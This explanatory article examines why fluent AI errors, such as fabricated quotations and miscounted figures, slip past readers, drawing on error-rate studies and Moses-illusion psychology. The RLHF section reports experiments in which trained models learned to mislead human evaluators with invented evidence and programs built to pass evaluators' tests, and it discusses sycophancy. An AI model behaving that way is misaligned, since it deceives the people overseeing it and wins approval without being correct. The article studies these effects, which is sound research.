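# Fluent, plausible errors in AI-generated text and why they seldom reduce user trust

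## What a fluent error is and how it could affect trust

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Most of their output is grammatical, well organised and correct. Some of it is wrong, but the errors tend to be as well written as the rest. People ordinarily lose confidence in a source when they notice it has made a mistake, so a source whose mistakes go unnoticed may keep more trust than it deserves. Researchers in psychology, translation and human–computer interaction have run experiments on how readers deal with such errors.

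A book published in May 2026 is a well-documented case. Steven Rosenbaum, the director of a media nonprofit, wrote *The Future of Truth* about the effects of AI on truth, and he used ChatGPT and Claude in researching, writing and editing it. Five days after publication, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation. In the Times's report, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the technology journalist Kara Swisher said that a passage attributed to her was not hers. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to one of her books do not appear in it and are also wrong. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, recognised her own words, but they came from a radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. Lee McIntyre, who writes on "post-truth" politics, had said only the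 first half of one quotation, though he found the second half consistent with his work.

In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 quotations that did not hold up. The manuscript had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He recalls that the AI tools had also given him dead web addresses and false document identifiers, which were easy to catch. Some of the errors that "read cleanly" got through. The article defends his own conduct, and the account of the editing is his alone, but it is undisputed that invented quotations reached print.

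Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* discusses the book alongside an earlier case. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because, according to its *Editor's Note* (2026), it contained AI-generated quotations that the named source never said. In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Dupré reports that Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, said he had used ChatGPT while ill with a fever to help with a faulty extraction tool, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for the source's actual words. The source, an engineer named Scott Shambaugh, pointed out the mistake. Both writers knew more than most people about language models' failings. Two cases that came to light cannot show how often such errors stay hidden, but they do show that knowing about the problem in general is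 weak protection against a particular error.

### Fluent errors and visible failures

A fluent error is a false or misleading statement, or an omission, in text that is grammatical, well organised and plausible. The Swisher passage was false, while the Broussard quotation was misleading because every word was real but the source was wrong.

Omissions are the least obvious part of the definition. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026. The answers were often accurate, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* also describes models that gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Such an answer may be accurate for a reader in England but mislead a reader in Scotland, and nothing in the text shows either of them that a qualification is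 missing.

Numbers can be plausible in the same way. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the same study, says Gemini gave a figure of 12,210 when asked about small-boat arrivals in Britain in the first half of 2026. Full Fact's checkers worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals of 1 August. A reader would have had to redo the calculation with the official daily figures to find the error.

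A visible failure, unlike a fluent error, is one that a reader can recognise without knowing the subject. Garbled text is the clearest example, and absurd claims and refusals are others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* divides responses to factual questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, in which the model gives no specific answer, and ranks errors as worse than abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one right answer each, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time and its older o4-mini 1%. An abstention is a nuisance, but the user knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere.

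The boundary between the two kinds of failure depends partly on what the reader does. An invented web address looks like any other until someone clicks on it. Rosenbaum's dead links were easy to catch this way, but a quotation from a printed book has no built-in test.

The more common term, "hallucination", differs somewhat in meaning from "fluent error". In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) write that it usually means plausible content that is factually incorrect or unverifiable, and they distinguish output that contradicts its source material from output that adds something unsupported. Omitted caveats and real quotations attributed to the wrong source are fluent errors, but they don't fit that definition well. A hallucination that any reader would recognize as absurd is not a fluent error.

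### How often current systems err

Language models have no single error rate, because the rate depends on the question, the system and the definition of an error. The closest thing to a direct measurement for everyday use comes from a developer, OpenAI. It sampled ordinary ChatGPT traffic for its 2025 GPT-5 models, with web browsing on, and found at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses from the slower gpt-5-thinking and 11.6% of those from the faster gpt-5-main.

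OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the documentation for its August update, reports that in the company's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. One cannot apply that reduction to the 2025 figures, because the older model in the comparison is different and OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts. Another language model graded the responses.

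Results vary more in outside tests. The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, ran 4,326 searches through Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were right 85% of the time with the Gemini 2 model in October and 91% with Gemini 3 in February. Google disputes the study. Results were worse for news. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, including invented details and outdated information.

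The measured error rate depends heavily on the test, as two measurements of much the same thing showed before the American elections of November 2026. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found a factual error in nearly 40% of chatbot answers about the elections, while the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear one in 5.1%. The press published Forum AI's headline figure without its method, so readers could not tell how much of the difference came from the questions and how much from the scoring.

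Errors can be counted more reliably in narrower tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often models recommend software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install by name, that do not exist. Across almost 40,000 outputs per model, invented names made up between 3.63% of package mentions (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). The best result was no better than in a 2024 study, where it was 3.59%. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, 2.15%, when errors were counted by output instead of by mention, largely because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. These refusals are failures that users can see, and they lower the error rate without making the remaining answers more dependable.

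*HalluHard* (2026), a deliberately difficult benchmark, gives much higher rates on programming questions. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode with web search, the rates were 11.3% in Python and 18.0% in Elixir, a less common language.

These counts show that errors persist at a rate of several per cent in routine use and a far higher rate on hard questions, but they do not separate the errors that a reader would spot at once from the ones that read well. The rates may also help explain why personal experience is a poor guide. If a system errs at random in one answer out of twenty, a user who carefully checks ten answers has about a 60% chance of finding no errors.

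### From the error to the user's opinion

Between the production of an error and any change in trust lie several steps, and the effect can stop at each of them.

Linguistic fluency is how natural and well formed the text itself is. The sentence "Britain and France made peace at Utrecht in 1715" gives the wrong year, but it is as fluent as the correct version, which says 1713. Translation researchers distinguish fluency from adequacy, which is how fully a translation keeps the meaning of its source, because a translation can score well on one and badly on the other.

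Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. It varies between readers, so a tax lawyer may easily read a statute that her client finds difficult. Readers also rely on surface cues, which are features such as polish, length, formatting, citations or tone that they use to judge quality without testing the content. Oliveira and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. They observed that the evaluators did not clearly separate correctness from relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. The study rests partly on observers' notes, and its tasks and scoring forms changed between rounds, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how much it happens.

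The reader then either notices the error or misses it. Suppose 10 of a text's 100 sentences contain an error, and a reader flags 12 sentences, 4 of them correctly. Her detection rate, the share of errors she flags, is 40%. She has missed six errors and raised eight false alarms, which are correct sentences flagged as wrong. Experimenters need both counts, because a reader who flagged every sentence would miss no errors but would not have distinguished wrong sentences from correct ones. Readers can also miss an error when they know the facts. In a semantic illusion, for example, people accept a sentence with a wrong but related term even though they know the right one. Psychologists call this kind of failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect".

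A reader who doubts a claim can look it up, and a careful reader may check even without a particular doubt. But the check can fail. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers from Gemini 3, so a user who followed the links would often have found no confirmation of a true claim.

The answer counts for or against the system only after all this. Trust is the belief or attitude that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. It differs from reliance, which is acting on the system's output and which researchers measure by behaviour. An accountant who rates a chatbot two out of five and still pastes its figures into a client's report trusts it little but relies on it a good deal.

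Calibration is the match between how often a user thinks answers are right and how often they are. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who expects nine answers in ten to be right, from a system that gets nine in ten right, is well calibrated. But if she cannot tell which answers are wrong, she has no discrimination and does not know which ones to check. Missing an error also distorts her estimate of the system's accuracy, because she counts the wrong answer as correct. This raises the system's perceived reliability, which is the share of its answers she believes to be correct.

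The remaining questions are why readers miss these errors and whether their trust stays intact because they miss them. The main reason they miss them could be the text itself, ordinary reading habits, a lack of knowledge, or the time and effort that checking takes.

Knowing whether users notice errors would not tell us whether those errors reduce trust. Users may notice errors and forgive them because the tool saves time, or blame their own instructions. They may also lose trust but keep relying on the system. Rosenbaum noticed the dead links, found them more annoying than disastrous, and kept using the tools. If trust stays as high after errors people notice as after errors they miss, failure to notice cannot explain why it stays high. Comparing people who spotted an error with people who overlooked it is not enough to test this, because those who spotted it may have been more suspicious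 from the start. A fair test has to randomly vary how visible the error is, then measure trust and reliance separately.

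## Why language models produce errors that read like correct text

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a program until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text. In post-training, they turn this "base model" into a chatbot that follows instructions and, they hope, avoids false claims. Pretraining makes a model much better at writing fluently than at getting facts right. Post-training is supposed to correct this, but the usual ways of grading models favour guessing, and training on people's ratings can favour errors that people miss.

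### Why grammar is easier to learn than facts

The training text contains a huge number of sentences like "Maria Keller was born on 14 March 1962", so the model learns that a date belongs after "born on" and how people write dates. The birthday of Keller, an imaginary person, may appear in one obituary or nowhere, and nobody could work it out from her name. The model can still complete the sentence with a date that looks right, even if it is wrong.

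OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives two examples involving its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. Asked for the day and month of his birthday, but only if it knew them, the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. His birthday is in the autumn. Three chatbots asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation gave three different titles, including "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". All were wrong, though any of them could have been the title of a real computer science thesis.

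Language models can also miscount letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" instead of one, probably in part because models process text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K) and not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model can fix counting errors, but it still cannot recall a birthday that was not in its training text. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text.

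### How rare facts set a minimum error rate

Kalai and his co-authors turn this observation into a mathematical bound by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. One sets a cutoff and counts everything above it as valid. The test for this task mixes valid and wrong statements in equal parts, so tossing a coin would misclassify half of them. For any base model, they prove that

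error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The second term on the right is small for most factual questions. A birthday question has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces texts above the cutoff and how often such texts occur in the real data. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. If a model cannot distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones, its misclassification rate is near 50% and the bound puts its error rate near 100%. This makes sense because a model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates is nearly always wrong.

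To estimate how many facts a model has no information about, the paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species new to her is then roughly 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The share of facts that appear once indicates how much of the same kind of information is missing from the text, so the facts the model gets wrong may not be the ones that appear once. The exact theorem subtracts corrections, which are small when there is a lot of data. With a billion training examples and a well-calibrated model, the minimum error rate in this example is about 19%.

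*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the paper's peer-reviewed successor, uses recurring facts as a contrast. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text.

The result assumes that the training text contains no errors and that no fact gives any clue to another. Errors in real training text should raise the rate, while clues, such as a name that may hint at a person's nationality, should lower it. *Innovation* (2026) points out a further limit in the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala on which this work builds. That framework has no independent notion of truth, and a "fact" is any statement that the source documents could contain. A model trained only on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a true statement that is absent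 from Wikipedia.

The bound does not make errors inevitable in a finished product, either. Kalai and his co-authors describe a program that looks up a fixed set of answers, does arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it fails at the goal of pretraining, which is to reproduce the patterns of ordinary text. Post-training could in principle teach a chatbot to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

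### Why grading makes guesses worthwhile

Kalai and his co-authors argue that developers' own tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and use the scores to decide which methods and models to keep. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in their 2025 paper give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer also scores zero, so a guess can gain points but never lose them. Students likewise answer every question when an exam has no penalty for wrong answers.

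A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces this to p − t, which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the expected score for answering is positive only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The table gives the expected score for answering at several levels of confidence.

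| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Error costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Error costs 3 (t = 0.75) | Error costs 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Every number in the first column of scores is positive, so under right-or-wrong grading, even a birthday picked at random has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

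The scoring rule can determine which of two models looks better. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on about half. O4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. But if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

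Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard against errors on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. When the question did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, and the safeguard improved scores at every penalty. (With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, so they would have done better to abstain from every question.

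The experiment shows that a method can reduce errors and still receive a lower accuracy score. It does not show how much of the error rate in commercial chatbots comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Measuring that would require evidence on how companies choose between models, which they mostly do not publish.

### What human raters reward

Developers also train models on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the first model to score well on those predictions. The method cannot penalise an error that the raters miss, and if raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct but hesitant one, the method rewards the wrong answer.

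Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what human ratings of text capture. Crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models, for ten kinds of fault. Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less, so a model trained on these scores would be penalized more for declining to answer than for getting a fact wrong.

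In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked a sample of the texts themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. In ordinary texts, the crowdworkers reported factual errors 4.3% of the time and the researchers 20.3%. In authoritative texts, the crowdworkers reported fewer, 2.2%, while the researchers found more, 24.6%. The gap was smallest for cautious texts, at 7.1% against 12.5%. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so many probably did not check thoroughly. The researchers' own checks are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing, but the gap is large, and it widened when only the requested tone changed.

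These ratings show what RLHF could reward, but the study had only preliminary evidence of what it does reward. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar scores, but the models also differed in many other ways.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after the training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long for most people to read in that time. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They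 could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers ran the training twice, once using ratings of similar arguments and once using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. A pilot study had shown that the evaluators relied on similar checks.

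| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

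Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. They worked just as hard, using the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

The training made wrong outputs harder to recognize. Before it, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators easily spotted. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence looked more relevant. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, but they often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed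 the evaluator's own tests.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, and the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning as such. But the study used small models, now several generations old, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots, whose developers use larger models and other sources of feedback.

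Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to agree with its user, a tendency known as sycophancy. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that sycophancy compounds researchers' confirmation bias when they ask a model to assess their interpretations. An error that supports what the reader already believes is probably harder to notice than one that contradicts it.

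### From non-answers to plausible wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a similar shift across families of models. They tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which included refusals and text that did not answer the question.

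Larger models and models with post-training gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. For example, an early model might get 30 of 100 questions right, avoid 50 and get 20 wrong, while a later one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The later model is twice as accurate, but a user who gets an answer from it can't easily tell whether that answer is right. In the study, avoidance almost disappeared with GPT-4, and it did not rise much on harder questions, where it would have been most useful.

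Much of the early avoidance came from base models producing text that could not be read as an answer, rather than from caution. Readers could at least see these failures. Post-training then taught the models to follow instructions. When the later models did avoid a question, they more often said they didn't know the answer, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress.

The study left out models that use external tools or write out extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the problems still occur, but not how often.

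Newer tests show that some models have moved back towards abstention. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models by asking them to classify 200 invented species of microbe. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. About a third of responses gave a classification anyway, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 correctly gave no classification in 97.5% of cases and Grok 4 in 96%. The test favoured caution, since a model that answered "NA" every time would have got full marks.

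The SimpleQA comparison is stronger evidence on this point because the questions had real answers. The newer OpenAI model made about two-thirds fewer errors and lost only two percentage points of accuracy, so the loss of avoidance that Zhou and colleagues found can be reversed. Developers could train for this by using the penalties in the table above as a reward, which would make abstaining the better choice whenever the model's confidence is below the threshold. It is unclear from OpenAI's figures whether such a reward produced the improvement. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, still answered 48% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong.

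## Semantic illusions and shallow reading

Experiments that began four decades before ChatGPT show that a well-written error can mislead even readers who know the facts. When psychologists ask "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two". Most of those who give this answer know that Noah, not Moses, took the animals in the Bible. This mistake, called the Moses illusion, is the best-known semantic illusion.

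### The basic experiment

Erickson and Mattson first documented the illusion in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They warned participants that some questions might be impossible to answer, then asked them a set of questions that included four trick questions like the one about Moses. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that the participants gave the illusory answer 52.3% of the time despite having the relevant knowledge.

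In their second study, Erickson and Mattson moved the wrong name to the front ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether the statement was true or false. The rate of illusory answers fell to 26.5%, but both the name's position and the task had changed, from answering a question to judging a statement. Büttner (2002) separated these two changes in her doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark*. She found more illusions with questions than with statements, but the position of the wrong word in a statement made no significant difference. Much of the drop may therefore have come from the task, because people look more critically at a sentence when they are asked to judge it than when they are asked to answer it.

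Researchers also have to check that participants know the story. After the trick questions, they usually ask for each fact directly, for example "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?", and count only the questions whose fact the participant knew. When Speckmann and Unkelbach did this with 200 American online workers, the participants knew 73.2% of the facts. They gave illusory answers to 54% of all the questions and 52% of those whose facts they knew, so ignorance explained very little of the illusion. The check is strict, since a person may recognise that "Moses" is wrong without being able to recall "Noah".

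### Why people miss the wrong name

Many people who fall for the illusion say afterwards that they never saw the wrong name, but participants in Erickson and Mattson's study fell for it while reading the questions aloud. Reder and Kusbit (1991) measured how long people spent on each word and found that they spent, if anything, slightly longer on the wrong name when they missed the error than when they caught it. If they had missed the error because they skipped the name, they should have spent less time on it.

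People may also notice the error and politely correct it. If a colleague points at a pencil and asks for "that pen", most of us hand over the pencil. To test this, Reder and Kusbit told some participants to ignore any errors and answer the intended question, and others to say "can't say" whenever a question contained an error. If people notice errors and then correct them, ignoring errors takes an extra step and should be harder than reporting them. But ignoring errors was faster and produced fewer mistakes, as Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) summarise in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*.

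Speckmann and Unkelbach point out that this argument assumes participants remembered and followed their instructions. They ran a more direct test with 98 students and 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained an error. Every question offered "can't say" as an option, so nobody had to repair a bad question to be helpful. The students still chose the illusory answer to 49% of the questions with errors. They chose "can't say" nearly four times as often for these questions as for the sound ones, so they evidently understood what the option was for.

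A third explanation is that people know the fact but fail to recall it. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts just before answering questions. A participant might read that Clark Kent becomes Superman when he changes in a phone booth, and later be asked who he becomes when he changes in a toll booth. Studying made the answers faster and more accurate, but participants did not notice more of the errors. They could recall the fact but did not compare it closely enough with the question.

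### Partial matching

Reder and Kusbit concluded that people check a sentence against memory only partially. On this account, the reader does so without deliberation. The sentence as a whole reminds her of a familiar story, and she compares each word with what the story leads her to expect there. If the two overlap enough, she accepts the word and reads on.

The table works through three names. The list of features and the threshold, three out of five, are invented for illustration.

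| What the Ark story leads the reader to expect | Noah | Moses | Nixon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A figure from the Old Testament | Yes | Yes | No |
| Received commands from God | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a story that involves water | Yes | Yes | No |
| Took the animals on the Ark | Yes | No | No |
| Overlap | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Result with a threshold of 3 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

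"Moses" lacks the one feature that matters but has enough of the others to be accepted. A reader who raised her threshold to five would notice the error, but she would also reject many true sentences for being worded differently from her memory of them. A correct sentence about "the patriarch who saved the animals", for example, also leaves out some of the features.

Kamas and colleagues describe the same process as a network of connected ideas, in which each word in the question passes activation to the ideas linked to it. "Moses" has many links to the Ark story and so helps to activate it, whereas "Nixon" has none and draws activation away from it. *The Moses illusion* favours a two-stage account, in which a first pass flags possible mismatches and readers carefully inspect only the flagged words. That would explain why people who know the story well can still fall for the illusion, since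 they don't inspect "Moses" carefully if the first pass fails to flag it.

The theory predicts that the illusion will be stronger when the wrong word is more similar to the right one, and it is. Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Adam, Abraham and Nixon. The more closely a name was related to Noah, the more people accepted it, and "Nixon" produced no illusion. Similar sound alone had little effect in their study, though it may add to the effect of similar meaning. Büttner describes experiments by Shafto and MacKay (2000) in which people accepted a question about what Louis Armstrong, rather than Neil Armstrong, said when he first stepped onto the moon. Shafto and MacKay attributed this to the shared surname, but Büttner objects that the names are also related in meaning, since both men were famous Americans. The illusion was strongest when the wrong name resembled the right one in both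 sound and meaning, as when Lyndon Johnson replaced Andrew Johnson, another vice president who became president after an assassination.

Kamas and colleagues tested more directly whether the matching depends on features. Just before some of the trick questions, they asked about something that distinguishes the wrong person from the right one, such as "What sea did Moses part?" Before others, they asked about something the two people share, such as which religions study the story of Moses, or asked an unrelated question. The illusion rate was 30% after a question about a difference, 41% after one about a similarity and 42% after an unrelated one. Participants said they had not noticed the different types of question. Thinking about the Red Sea first apparently made them less likely to mistake Moses for Noah.

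Kamas and colleagues argue that memory could hardly work without tolerating such mismatches, because what we meet seldom matches exactly what we have stored. They cite S., a man with an extraordinary memory whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for years. S. found it hard to recognise faces because they kept changing with people's moods. Similarly, a reader who required an exact match would have trouble with most of the correct sentences she read.

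### Good-enough comprehension

Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues argue more broadly that readers often settle for an understanding that is "good enough" for their purpose. In one of their best-known examples, people read "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Many say afterwards that Anna dressed the baby, although the grammar only allows the reading that she dressed herself while the baby played. They have kept a plausible first interpretation that the rest of the sentence rules out, and the mistake doesn't depend on remembering any fact.

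Barton and Sanford (1993) asked a similar question, "When an airplane crashes, where should the survivors be buried?" Many people start thinking about burial places without noticing that survivors are alive. Spotting the problem requires only the meaning of a common word, not knowledge of history or scripture. But survivors and burial both fit a story about a plane crash. People detected the problem less often when the question contained additional information relevant to the answer, while irrelevant information did not have this effect. Barton and Sanford concluded that people do not examine individual words carefully when the context gives them enough to answer the question.

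Kamas and colleagues note that this explanation is incomplete. Their question about the Red Sea helped people notice the error, even though it had no bearing on how many animals were on the Ark. Both findings make sense if detection depends on how well a word fits the context and on which of its features the reader has in mind.

Readers will even accept sentences with no coherent meaning. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* (Leivada, Mitrofanova and Westergaard, 2021) tested 276 Greek speakers on sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which starts by comparing numbers of people and ends as if it were comparing numbers of visits. Those who spoke only Greek rejected such sentences outright only 39% of the time. Bilingual speakers living abroad rejected 56% of them, but took longer over every kind of sentence. The two groups did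 about equally well on ordinary sentences, with 83% and 84% correct. The bilinguals may have differed from the others in more than language, so the difference between the groups is less informative than how often both accepted nonsense.

Good-enough comprehension and partial matching are compatible. Partial matching is one way a check can stop too early, and according to the good-enough account, much of reading works like this. The broader account is harder to test, because almost any mistake can be explained after the fact by saying the reader understood enough. It becomes more useful when researchers specify a task's demands and then vary them. Büttner reports that van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) did this by telling some participants to be accurate and forget about speed, and others to be both fast and accurate. The first group caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

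### Can people try harder?

If readers miss errors because they read superficially, drawing their attention to the incorrect word should help, and early studies suggested that it did. People rejected the statement more often when it began "It was Moses who took two animals", which emphasizes the name, than when it began "It was two animals of each kind". Printing the wrong name in capitals also reduced the illusion.

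Sentence structure can have the opposite effect and draw attention away from an error. Baker and Wagner (1987), whose work Büttner describes, wrote statements about bloodletting that replaced leeches with rats. In one version, the rats appeared in an aside ("Bloodletting, generally accomplished with the aid of rats, was thought to..."). In another, they were in the main clause and the supposed purpose of bloodletting was in the aside. People missed the error more often when it was in the aside. When "and" joined two equal clauses, people caught the error more often than they did in the aside, whichever clause it was in, so word order did not cause the effect. Readers tend to take the content of an aside for granted. In a biography, a date of birth between two commas is also an aside.

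Early studies of focus had mostly counted caught errors and not false alarms, so Kamas and colleagues suspected that some of the apparent improvements may have come from participants becoming more suspicious of everything. To check, they gave their own participants both sound and faulty questions and scored how well they told the two apart, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect discrimination.

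In one experiment, half the participants did the usual task of answering the questions and saying "can't say" to faulty ones. The rest only sorted the questions into normal and distorted. This second group took longer over each question and caught 62% of the errors, compared with 40% for the first group, but still missed 38% in questions whose facts they knew. They also rejected 11% of the sound questions, compared with 5% for the first group. Their discrimination score was 0.83 and the first group's was 0.79, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with 52 participants.

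Capitalising the critical word worked somewhat better. Across two experiments, participants gave the illusory answer to 34% of faulty questions in ordinary type and still did so for 25% when the critical word was in capitals. They became slightly better at discriminating, but also more suspicious: wrongly rejected questions rose from 4% to 9% in the first experiment and from 4% to 6% in the second. The experimenters also knew which word to capitalise, which someone reading a chatbot's answer does not.

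In two experiments with 613 students in total, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some participants 15 cents and others 30 cents for each correct answer, and deducted the same amount for each wrong one. Answering "don't know" cost nothing. Students at the higher rate could earn up to €12 on top of the basic fee, while a control group received only the fee.

| Responses to questions with an error | No reward | 15 cents per question | 30 cents per question |
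|---|---|---|---|
| Illusory answer | 45% | 41% | 39% |
| Correctly said it could not be answered | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Don't know | 9% | 11% | 12% |

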